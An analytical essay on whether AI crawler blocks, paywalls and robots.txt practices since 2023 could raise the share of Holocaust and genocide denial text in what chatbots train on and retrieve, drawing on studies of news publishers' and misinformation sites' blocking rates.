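# Do AI crawler blocks and paywalls give Holocaust and genocide denial sites a larger share of what chatbots learn from and retrieve?

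## How web pages reach chatbots, and what a growing denial share would mean

The language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude get most of their information about history from web pages. AI companies collect those pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Since 2023, many newspapers and other reputable publishers have told AI companies not to crawl their sites, and much of the testimony and scholarship on the Holocaust and other genocides requires a login or subscription. Websites that deny these crimes have less reason to restrict access because their owners want readers, and misinformation sites in general block AI crawlers less often than reputable sites do.

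If crawlers lose access to reputable pages but can still reach denial pages, denial could make up a larger share of what chatbots learn from and look up, even if deniers publish nothing new. Makhortykh (2024), in *AI and the Holocaust*, a paper for UNESCO, named denial websites in training data as one cause of false statements about the Holocaust. A growing share of denial pages would be a further problem, and no published study appears to have measured it directly.

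### Two routes from a page to an answer

Suppose a small museum in eastern Europe posts an account of how German police shot its town's Jews in 1942, with the names of the dead and a map of the grave. The account can reach a chatbot's users by two routes.

One way a web page reaches a chatbot is through training data. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, fetches the page and stores a copy. CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, may also fetch it. Common Crawl's free archive goes back to 2008 and supplies many AI developers. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes but was neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. CCBot favours sites that many other sites link to, and English is the dominant language, so a small museum's site could easily be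 missing. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive because some researchers want to study it.

Developers therefore filter the archive before they train on it. In early 2024 the Mozilla Foundation judged the popular filtered versions crude, because their makers had often targeted pornography and debris such as menu labels but left in much other harmful text. The remaining text goes into the training corpus, the text on which the model trains. Training software has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text, and after each attempt adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) to improve the prediction. The museum's account shifts those numbers very slightly, and a claim that appears on ten thousand pages shifts them more, which is why the proportions of different claims in the corpus might matter.

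The other route runs through search. A retrieval crawler visits the page and adds it to an index. When somebody asks about the town, the system searches the index, picks out a few pages and hands their text to the model, which composes a search-grounded answer from them. The system can also fetch a page on the spot because a user's question calls for it. The companies use separate crawlers for these jobs, as their own documentation and The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* describe:

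| Operator | Collects text for training | Indexes pages for search | Fetches a page at a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User (robots.txt may not apply) |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User (obeys robots.txt) |
| Meta | meta-externalagent | meta-webindexer | meta-externalfetcher (may bypass robots.txt) |

OpenAI lets the museum block its training crawler, GPTBot, and its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, independently. A site that blocks only the search crawler drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare link to it may still appear. Google's Google-Extended setting, by contrast, covers both the training of future Gemini models and the use of pages in the Gemini app's answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a separate control for the AI summaries in its ordinary search.

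The two routes also change at different speeds. OpenAI's search system takes about a day to adjust when a site changes its crawler permissions, while a trained model keeps what it learned from a page until the company replaces the model. Denial's share could therefore grow within a month in search results but only over years in training data, or it could grow in one and never in the other.

### Robots.txt, server blocks, logins and paywalls

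An owner who wants to keep a crawler out usually begins with robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of the site. Anthropic gives this example for its training crawler:

```
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the second names the pages it should not visit, with a single slash meaning all of them. To exclude Common Crawl, the owner puts CCBot in the first line instead.

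Martijn Koster, a software engineer, devised robots.txt in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. The standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and that an owner who needs real control should use something like a password. The Rio Times reports that a federal judge in New York took a similar view in December 2025, in a suit that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI. The judge found that robots.txt does not effectively control access, so ignoring it is not circumvention under US copyright law.

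The default matters more here. If a site's robots.txt file has no rule for a crawler and no general rule for all crawlers, everything is open to that crawler. Owners have to act only if they want to close a site, so a denial site whose owner has never heard of GPTBot is as available to GPTBot as one whose owner welcomes it. Most sites have no rules for AI crawlers; specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* found them on about 13% of 668,523 sites sampled in September 2026. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, gives a much higher figure, with 41.3% of sites blocking CCBot.

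Such an opt-out also does not remove text already in a training corpus. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as covering a site's "future materials".

Active blocking means that the server refuses to send the page. The owner, or a security service such as Cloudflare or Akamai, recognises the crawler by its name or network address and turns it away, whatever robots.txt permits. OpenAI lists robots.txt and active blocking separately in its advice to advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach. Anthropic warns that blocking its crawlers' addresses may stop them from reading robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler that gets a "not available" reply when it requests the file may treat the whole site as open.

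A page behind a login appears only to visitors who sign in. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl wrote that CCBot never tries to log in, in a reply on the archive's mailing list to Nayak (2025), *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*. A login therefore keeps testimony out of the archive even if the institution that hosts it does not object to AI.

Some paywalled sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the reader's browser to hide it. CCBot does not run such scripts, so it collects the full text unless robots.txt forbids the visit. Whether a paywalled history journal is missing from a corpus therefore depends partly on how its publisher built the paywall.

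A newer signal for opting out of training could also affect retrieval. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic published a draft for a single robots.txt entry that site owners could use to opt out of AI training by every participating company. Crawlers could still fetch the page, because the entry only records how the owner wants companies to use the text. Google plans to treat the entry as a refusal of Google-Extended where the site has not set that separately, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. A museum that meant only to stay out of training would then also disappear from the Gemini app's search-grounded answers.

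### What counts as denial

In October 2013, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its non-binding *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* by consensus. It defines denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place. Denial may include doubting the gas chambers, the mass shootings or the intention to destroy the Jewish people. The definition also covers the charge that Jews invented or exaggerated the genocide for gain.

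Distortion is the wider category, and IHRA gives five forms of it:

- excusing or minimising the Holocaust or its main elements, including the part that collaborators and allies of Nazi Germany played
- grossly understating the number of victims
- blaming the Jews for their own genocide
- presenting the Holocaust as a good thing
- shifting responsibility for the camps onto other nations or ethnic groups

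The line between denial and distortion is not sharp. The IHRA classes denying the "extent" of the extermination as denial and grossly understating the number of victims as distortion, so a site that puts the Jewish dead at 300,000 could be either. For counting purposes, a denial site is one that claims a documented atrocity did not happen or that its central facts are invented. A site that admits the killings but excuses them is classed as distortion and not counted. A researcher who drew the line elsewhere would get a different total.

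The question also applies to other genocides, including those of the Armenians, the Tutsi in Rwanda and the Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. IHRA's definition covers only the Holocaust and describes denial as an expression of antisemitism, so only its distinction between denial and distortion applies to these cases. The mix of sources also differs. Turkey's government rejects the charge of genocide against the Armenians, so some of the contested text is on official websites, which a blocklist of fringe sites would miss.

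### How the share can grow while denial stands still

Let D be the amount of denial text on some atrocity, in a given corpus or set of search results, and R the amount of reputable text. The denial share is

s = D / (D + R)

Now suppose that a proportion d of the denial text and a proportion r of the reputable text withdraw. What remains is (1 − d)D and (1 − r)R, so the odds of denial against reputable text become

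D/R × (1 − d)/(1 − r)

Only the difference between the two withdrawals matters. If d equals r, the share does not move, even if nine tenths of everything disappears.

Suppose a hypothetical corpus holds 1,000 pages on one massacre, 20 from denial sites and 980 from reputable ones, so the denial share is 2%. If reputable publishers withdraw half their pages and denial sites withdraw none, the ratio of denial pages to reputable ones doubles. The denial share rises to 3.9% (20 of 510 pages), even though nobody has added a denial page. If denial sites also withdrew a fifth of their pages, their share would still rise, to 3.2% (16 of 506).

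In the first case, denial's share doubles, which sounds very different from saying it rises by two percentage points, though both are accurate. Reputable pages still outnumber denial pages by more than 24 to 1. The problem becomes serious only when nearly all the reputable pages are withdrawn. With nine tenths of them gone, denial pages make up 20 of the remaining 118, or 17%.

The formula also leaves out pages that are neither reputable nor denialist, such as forum threads and hobbyists' pages. If 500 of the original 980 pages were of this kind and stayed open, losing half of the other 480 would raise denial's share only from 2% to 2.6%. A study that looks only at publishers' blocks will therefore tend to overstate the change.

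### What must hold for the worry to be right

Five things have to be true together, and the failure of any one would break the chain.

1. **Reputable text really leaves.** A line in robots.txt is not yet a departure. The crawler has to obey it, and no other site may carry the same text openly. Older copies matter more for history than for news, since an account of a 1942 shooting that a crawler collected in 2019 is about as useful now as it was then.

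2. **Denial text stays.** Inertia makes this likely, given the default. It is not certain, because a hosting company can close a denial site, and an owner who buys protection against bots may shut out AI crawlers without meaning to.

3. **Filters let it through.** A filter is one more withdrawal and follows the same arithmetic. If it discards half of the 20 denial pages and none of the 490 remaining reputable ones, the share is back at exactly 2%. A filter that looks only for obscene words may do the reverse, since honest accounts of atrocities are full of violence and a pseudo-scholarly denial tract can be quite decorous.

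4. **No substitute fills the gap.** Encyclopaedias, court records and open-access books cover some of the same ground. AI companies can also buy what they may not crawl, though the US Copyright Office, as The Rio Times reports, found in May 2025 that the market for training licences was developing unevenly. Substitutes should be plentiful for Auschwitz and scarce for a massacre that two local historians have written about.

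5. **The model's answers change.** A model that trained on a corpus with 3.9% denial may answer exactly like one that saw 2%, particularly as companies train their models further after this first stage and can correct them there. Search-grounded answers leave less slack. The model reads only a few pages before it writes, and if one of five comes from a denial site, the share for that answer is 20%, whatever it is across the web.

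## News publishers' blocks on AI crawlers since 2023

Newspapers and broadcasters hold much of the reputable text on any recent atrocity: dispatches from the time, trial reports, interviews with survivors and obituaries. They also block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tracked 2,551 of the most visited sites up to October 2024 and found that only 12–14% fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. Among leading news sites, 48% had blocked OpenAI by the end of 2023. If reputable text is becoming unavailable to AI crawlers, the loss should be largest in news.

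### The first wave and the first reversals

OpenAI released its crawlers on 7 August 2023, with instructions for blocking them. On 28 September Google's *An update on web publisher controls* announced Google-Extended.

For the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, examined archived robots.txt files for the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. Blocking OpenAI was most common among print titles, at 57%, compared with 31% of outlets that had started online. Fletcher counted a site as blocking OpenAI if it refused either GPTBot or ChatGPT-User, so the 48% figure does not separate blocks on training from blocks on retrieval.

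In the United States, 79% of the leading news sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in both Poland and Mexico. American reporting on the Holocaust was therefore becoming less available to OpenAI while most of the leading Polish sites stayed open, so any effect on denial sites' share would have differed between English and Polish.

No site in Fletcher's sample lifted a block during 2023, but some publishers did in 2024. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. More than ten sites owned by the publisher Future dropped their restrictions in May 2024 without a publicly known deal, and its chief executive said that August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI.

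### Blocking by default

For the first two years, publishers had to block AI crawlers themselves if they wanted to keep them out. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites, according to DCNews. Before that change, in October 2024, Liu and colleagues found Cloudflare's AI-blocking option switched on at only 107 of 1,875 popular sites that used the service.

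Cloudflare also writes preferences into its customers' robots.txt files. According to Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt"*, these preferences cover more than 3.8 million domains. They allow search, refuse training and leave use in AI answers for the owner to decide. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google does not act on them. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements and allows search crawlers.

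These defaults apply regardless of what a site publishes. A denial site that joined Cloudflare in August 2025 would have received the same block as a local newspaper that joined that week, and either owner would have had to turn it off to let AI crawlers in. About 21% of all websites used Cloudflare in January 2026. Cloudflare's default blocking is the change since 2023 most likely to have closed denial sites along with reputable ones, although it doesn't cover older sites, and many denial sites are presumably older. Under the September 2026 default, new sites without advertising stay open, including denial sites.

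Some large publishers have gone further than Cloudflare by refusing every AI bot except those they have approved. Reuters and Time switched to these allowlists in May 2026, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The Atlantic had done the same in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. at the start of 2026. Allowlists appeal to publishers because an ordinary blocklist stops only the crawlers whose names they know. People Inc. had been blocking about 2,100 names, and its allowlist shut out more than 30,000.

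Time allows about 70 bots. Reuters approves a bot if its operator pays for a licence, or if the bot sends readers, keeps the site running or supports advertising. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* reports that the Reuters approved list includes crawlers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI. The OpenAI crawler on the list is the one ChatGPT uses to fetch pages, so ChatGPT can still draw on a Reuters report when a user asks about Srebrenica.

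### The shared training opt-out

Allowlists suit publishers with staff to maintain them. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a single robots.txt entry that would take site owners much less work. An owner would write `__usage_ai-training` where a crawler's name normally goes, then list the pages to keep out of training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day, and Google noted the plan under that date in the *Changelog* for its crawler documentation.

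None of those three companies honoured the entry at the time of the announcement. Search Engine Journal gives their timetables:

- Anthropic has started work but expects the change to take some time to reach all its services.
- OpenAI aims to honour the entry within a few months.
- Microsoft will apply it as it crawls from 1 February 2027.
- Google plans support in 2027, early in the year according to its documentation.

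Meta has praised the idea but not committed to it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has not endorsed Kelley's draft, which expires on 3 May 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

The companies also differ on what a refusal covers. Kelley's draft defines training as changing the learned parameters of a generative model. OpenAI has promised to respect refusals of "foundational generative AI training", a term that may be narrower, according to TechRadar. Microsoft, unlike Google, will treat training and retrieval separately, so a newspaper could refuse training and still appear in answers from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

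Under the draft, a general rule against all crawlers does not count as a refusal, so every website starts with no stated preference. Denial sites' share will grow only if owners of reputable sites add a refusal more often than deniers do. I expect this gap is most likely among small institutions.

 

A museum with no technical staff could not have kept track of thousands of crawler names, but it can add two lines to a file to block AI crawlers. If few newspapers covered a massacre, such a museum's pages may be most of the reputable text about it.

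### How many publishers block which crawlers

Two counts from 2026 look far apart. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported in January that 79% of almost 100 top news sites in the UK and US blocked at least one training crawler and that 71% blocked retrieval crawlers. Her figures come from BuzzStream, a digital public-relations platform. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies* covers 70 large publishers and gives much lower rates for individual crawlers. FT Strategies is a consultancy that advises publishers on AI, among other things, and it collected the files on 14 July 2026. The Portuguese news site ECO published more of the rates that November, in ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA*:

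| Crawler or setting | Operator | Use | Publishers that block it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive, much used for training | 68.6% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 57.1% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 55.7% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Search and answers | 51.4% |
| Google-Extended | Google | Training and Gemini answers | 47.1% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training and indexing | 41.4% |
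| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Meta | Pages at a user's request | 37.1% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Search | 22.9% |
| Googlebot | Google | Search | 0% |

The figures for training crawlers differ mostly because the two studies counted different things. BuzzStream counted a site if it blocked at least one of six training crawlers, while FT Strategies' 55.7% is for GPTBot alone. FT Strategies also reports that 57 of 70 publishers (81%) fully block at least one AI crawler of any type, which is very close to BuzzStream's result.

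The gap for retrieval is wider, 71% against 22.9%, and the choice of crawlers probably explains much of it. BuzzStream's retrieval list has four crawlers, including ChatGPT-User and Claude-Web. Anthropic's current documentation does not list Claude-Web, so a publisher that blocked it years ago and has changed nothing since may count as blocking retrieval even though Anthropic's current search crawler can still access its site. FT Strategies counts only full blocks, and its sample includes 23 publishers that block GPTBot but give OAI-SearchBot at least partial access.

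Both samples consist of big outlets, so neither gives a rate for regional papers. FT Strategies also chose many of its 70 because they were involved in public arguments about licensing or crawler access. The rise over time is clearer. In February 2024, Press Gazette, the trade publication Tobitt writes for, found that 61 of the 106 biggest UK and US news sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler.

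None of these percentages measures a share of text. The earlier hypothetical corpus had 20 denial pages and 980 reputable ones. If 300 of the reputable pages are news, and 55.7% of those drop out while all the denial pages stay, denial's share of the corpus rises from 2% to 2.4%. The low blocking rates of misinformation sites make it plausible that the denial pages would stay. If all 980 reputable pages were news, denial's share would rise to 4.4%. News blocks therefore matter most for a recent massacre known mainly through press coverage.

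### Why Google is a separate case

No publisher in FT Strategies' sample fully blocks Googlebot, because doing so would remove its site from Google's search results. News pages therefore remain available to AI Overviews, the summaries Google places in those results.

Publishers cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI Overviews by blocking Google-Extended, which is a setting with no crawler of its own. AI Overviews are part of Google Search and use the pages that Googlebot collects for it, whether or not a publisher blocks Google-Extended. For a long time, a publisher who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to block Googlebot or restrict the previews of its pages in search. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms that the preview controls also apply to AI Overviews.

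The UK's Competition and Markets Authority consulted on this problem and in 2026 introduced a requirement that Google let websites opt out of AI search features. Google made such an opt-out available worldwide in August. Google says that a site can use it to refuse features such as AI Overviews without affecting its ranking in the rest of Search. It also says that the opt-out does not cover AI training, which a site must still block through Google-Extended.

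Inclusion remains the default, however, and Digiday reports that publishers find the right barely usable because Google has been slow to provide the data they need to judge what they would lose by opting out. Publishers opt out through Search Console, the account where owners manage their sites' place in Google Search, and its settings, unlike a robots.txt file, are not public. If many newspapers did opt out, AI Overviews on a recent atrocity would have fewer good pages to draw on, and counts like those of BuzzStream and FT Strategies would not show the change.

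### Whether crawlers obey

From September 2024 to March 2025, Liu and colleagues used two small websites of their own to test whether AI crawlers follow robots.txt. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a general rule, and the other's disallowed each AI crawler by name. The researchers linked to the sites from other pages and logged every visit.

Nine AI crawlers visited the sites in the study unprompted, and seven of them followed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and took the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, but complied when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the sites. Crawlers run by outside companies that serve apps in ChatGPT's store complied far less often. Of 23 such crawlers, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one read it and complied.

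This is fairly good evidence that the blocks work against crawlers that collect training data, since GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot are the ones publishers most want to stop. The evidence has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues identified crawlers by their declared names and network addresses, so they would have missed a scraper posing as an ordinary browser. OpenAI has also since dropped its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *openai revises chatgpt crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

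TollBit, which sells publishers tools for monitoring and charging AI bots, found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday. TollBit gains if publishers believe that robots.txt is not enough, so the figure deserves some caution. It is gloomier than the experiment's result, but the two need not conflict. TollBit counted scrapes, while Liu and colleagues counted crawlers, and a few crawlers that violate the rules and visit constantly could account for the 30%. Some of these scrapes may also be fetches on behalf of chatbot users, which would affect search-grounded answers but hardly affect training.

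Publishers' own mistakes weaken the blocks further. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising industry's standards body IAB Tech Lab, told a London audience in January 2026 that his organisation had found many typos and faulty settings in publishers' instructions to AI bots.

Counts of robots.txt files also miss sites that block crawlers at the server. Liu and colleagues requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 1,433 sites blocked the requests. Only 35 of those sites had also named the two crawlers in robots.txt. Crawlers have therefore lost access to some reputable text that isn't reflected in any of the publisher counts, and the same could be true of some denial text.

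### Old copies and paid access

The shared opt-out cannot undo past scraping, as Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* points out, and neither can the older blocks. Common Crawl keeps its earlier collections, and Liu and colleagues used them to recover two years of old robots.txt files. A newspaper that blocked CCBot in September 2023 may still have 15 years of articles in those collections, including its coverage of the Srebrenica trials in The Hague. A training corpus mainly loses reporting published after the block, such as stories about newly opened graves, late prosecutions and atrocities committed since 2023.

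Retrieval depends much more than training on a site's current state. Katsur told publishers that it is "never too late to block" because AI companies have to return to a page to keep their answers current. If news blocks have increased denial's share of the pages that chatbots draw on for answers about an older genocide, the increase is therefore more likely in search-grounded answers than in training, even though publishers block search crawlers less often.

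Licences give AI companies some of the text that crawler blocks withhold. FT Strategies lists 30 publicly known relationships between publishers and AI or AI-search companies, but a publisher's robots.txt does not reliably show whether it has one. The Associated Press works with OpenAI and blocks GPTBot. El País blocks PerplexityBot although its owner, PRISA Media, is a partner of Perplexity. In such cases the AI company may receive articles through a private feed. Time and The Wall Street Journal also have agreements with OpenAI, and they do not block its crawlers.

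The effect of the blocks therefore depends on who is building the model. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta can pay for news that they are not allowed to crawl. A university group or small company usually has no budget for licences and may rely on Common Crawl, whose crawler is the one blocked most often in FT Strategies' sample. Denial material is therefore more likely to gain share in such a group's corpus than in OpenAI's. Search Engine Journal doubts that blocking will bring small publishers licensing offers, since Reuters, which has signed deals, already had a newswire business. A regional paper that followed a massacre and its trials for twenty years could block every crawler and never get an offer from an AI company. Its later reporting would then be missing from both licensed and free collections.

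## A comparison of robots.txt files at reputable and misinformation sites

Newspapers' blocks raise denial sites' share only if those sites block AI crawlers less often than newspapers do. Nobody appears to have counted blocks at denial sites, but one study has counted them at misinformation sites in general. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. They posted the paper in October 2025 and published it at the Web Conference, a computer science meeting, in 2026.

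### How the researchers compared the sites

Both lists came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites for political bias and factual accuracy. The misinformation list contains sites that the organisation labels "questionable" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience" and rates low or very low for factual reporting and low for credibility. The reputable list contains sites rated high or very high for factual reporting and high for credibility, and excludes outlets with a strong political lean.

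The researchers then compiled 63 user agents, the names by which AI crawlers identify themselves. They requested each site's robots.txt file three times from computers in Germany, Sweden, the United States, Brazil, Africa, Asia and Australia, and kept the most permissive valid response. The results were similar in every location. To track changes over time, they read the Internet Archive's copies of the files from six dates, four months apart, from September 2023 to May 2025.

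### What the robots.txt files showed

Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named 0.77.

These percentages leave out sites with no robots.txt file, which are open to crawlers by default. Only 493 of the 672 working misinformation sites had the file, compared with 3,179 of the 3,299 working reputable sites. Among all working sites, about 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites disallow AI crawlers, so the original percentages slightly overstate how often misinformation sites do so.

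"At least one AI crawler" is a loose test, however, because a site passes it by blocking any of the 63. At four of the six dates, the AI crawler that misinformation sites disallowed most often was PetalBot, which belongs to the Chinese company Huawei and has little to do with ChatGPT or Claude. The rates for individual crawlers in May 2025 are more useful:

| Crawler or setting | Reputable sites that fully disallow it | Misinformation sites that fully disallow it |
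|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Google-Extended | 43.7% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot | 42.2% | 3.0% |

The CCBot figures matter most for developers who rely on Common Crawl. The share of reputable sites that disallowed CCBot was 4.8% in September 2023 and grew tenfold over the next 20 months.

The share of reputable sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites that did so doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%, although Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers* describes it as flat. The gap still widened from about 18 percentage points to about 50 because the misinformation sites' share started so low.

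The counts of crawlers blocked per site are less reliable than these percentages. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that the median reputable site disallowed more than 25 AI crawlers by early 2025, but also that only about a quarter of reputable sites disallow more than 10. These figures can hardly both be right, since a median above 25 would mean that at least half of the sites disallow more than 10. The share of sites that block at least one crawler doesn't depend on either figure.

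### Whether popularity explains the gap

The researchers concluded that popularity alone does not explain the gap. The reputable sites in the sample tend to be more popular, and popular sites usually have more staff and more to protect, so the researchers checked whether the gap might reflect size more than reliability. Using Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity, they found that the two groups behaved alike among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but diverged clearly further down the ranking.

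That seems right, although the check is rough because it plots the ranks of sites that block AI crawlers and doesn't pair each misinformation site with a reputable site of similar popularity. Popularity also seems to matter within the misinformation group. Of the 13 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 that had a robots.txt file, four fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites overall, but 13 sites is too small a sample to be conclusive. The researchers leave other explanations, such as how a site makes its money, to future work.

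The robots.txt files of misinformation sites resemble those of most websites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 6.0% of websites disallowed Perplexity's crawler and 6.5% disallowed ChatGPT-User. Misinformation sites block AI crawlers a little less often (9.1%) than the popular sites that Liu and colleagues tracked (12–14%). Most of the gap between reputable and misinformation sites therefore comes from newspapers' decisions, and comparing misinformation sites with other kinds of reputable sites might show a much smaller gap.

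### A quarter of misinformation sites turned ClaudeBot away

A server can block crawlers that its robots.txt allows, so Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested for active blocking, using a method adapted from Liu and colleagues.

The researchers first requested each site's homepage under their own crawler's name, then repeated the request as "ClaudeBot" and as "anthropic-ai", changing only the name. If a server delivered the page to their own crawler but refused it to ClaudeBot, they counted the site as actively blocking ClaudeBot. Finally, they repeated the original request and dropped any site whose response had changed, since the refusal might have had another cause. They chose Anthropic's names because the company did not publish its crawlers' network addresses at the time, so servers had little besides the name to identify its crawlers.

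The initial request succeeded at 2,877 reputable sites and 576 misinformation sites. Of these, the following refused the two crawlers:

| Crawler refused | Reputable sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | 711 (24.8%) | 147 (25.6%) |
| anthropic-ai | 516 (18.0%) | 58 (10.2%) |
| Both | 486 (16.9%) | 56 (9.8%) |

Only 3% of the misinformation sites disallowed ClaudeBot in robots.txt, but a quarter refused to send it a page, which is about as often as reputable sites refused. Fast Company Middle East's phrase "open-door policy" does not fit the misinformation sites that refused.

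Reputable sites were still more likely to refuse both crawlers, but the ClaudeBot result matters more here because Anthropic's current documentation does not list anthropic-ai.

Cloudflare's AI-blocking option is a plausible reason that 91 misinformation sites block ClaudeBot but not anthropic-ai. The option did the same when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2024. Neither team checked whether Cloudflare was responsible at the misinformation sites. If it was, those sites probably block GPTBot and CCBot too, because the option also covered them. It did not cover OAI-SearchBot, so the same sites could block crawlers that collect training data but still allow ChatGPT's search crawler.

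Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also argue that reputable sites' servers behave more consistently with their robots.txt files than misinformation sites' servers do. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawlers, 230 (47%) also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 42% of all reputable sites disallow ClaudeBot in robots.txt. Reputable sites that block at the server are therefore only slightly more likely to have a matching rule than reputable sites overall. Few misinformation sites have a matching rule because few have any rule for AI crawlers.

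### What active blocking does to denial's share

Calculating the denial share suggests that the ClaudeBot finding does not cancel the gap in robots.txt. The calculation uses the hypothetical corpus of 20 denial pages and 980 reputable pages. It assumes that all the reputable pages are news, that denial sites behave like other misinformation sites, and that pages disappear from the corpus at the same rate as sites block crawlers.

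If ClaudeBot obeys robots.txt and no server blocks it, about 19 denial pages and 567 reputable pages remain, and the share that are denial pages rises from 2% to 3.3%.

If server blocks are unrelated to robots.txt rules, they remove about a quarter of the remaining pages from each group. That leaves about 14 denial pages and 426 reputable pages, so denial's share is still 3.3%. ClaudeBot therefore collects less text of both kinds than the robots.txt files alone would allow.

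If every server block at reputable sites duplicated a robots.txt rule and none at misinformation sites did, denial's share would reach only about 2.5%. The 47% overlap suggests that the actual share is much closer to 3.3%.

These rates are also old. The latest are from May 2025, two months before Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, which may have since closed some misinformation sites to those crawlers.

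### From misinformation sites to denial sites

Some denial sites meet the study's definition of misinformation. The Institute for Historical Review is one of the best-known American publishers of Holocaust denial. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Institute for Historical Review* labels it "questionable" and rates its factual reporting very low and its credibility low. It could therefore be among the 710 sites, but the study reports results only for the whole group and has no separate category for denial.

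That group is mostly political propaganda, conspiracy theories and false science, and the owners of those sites may run them quite differently from deniers. A site that relies on advertising has a commercial reason to block crawlers that bring no visitors, whereas the institute asks for donations and sells books. Media Bias/Fact Check reports that the institute's site gets minimal traffic. That puts it among the less popular sites, where the difference between reputable and misinformation sites' robots.txt files was clearest. Both facts make it less likely that the institute's robots.txt file blocks AI crawlers, but neither shows what the file contains.

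The Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust, an American denial group, has published a free online encyclopaedia, according to *Holocaust Denial* by the SPLC, a civil rights organisation that monitors hate groups. The committee's publishing arm still sells books, so not all of its material is free. Free access for readers also doesn't guarantee access for crawlers, as the server tests at misinformation sites showed.

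No published source appears to report the AI rules in either group's robots.txt files, or whether their servers block AI crawlers. The claim that denial sites are open to AI crawlers therefore rests on the default, which is that crawlers have access unless a site blocks them, and on how misinformation sites in general behave. On that evidence, a given denial site probably has no AI rule in robots.txt, but there may be roughly a one in four chance that its server blocks ClaudeBot.

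Media Bias/Fact Check also concentrates on English-language sources, so the study provides little evidence about Turkish sites that deny the Armenian genocide or Serbian sites that deny the Srebrenica genocide. Blocking rates at reputable news sites differ greatly between countries, as Fletcher found for Poland and the United States, so the gap between reputable and misinformation sites could be much smaller in another language.

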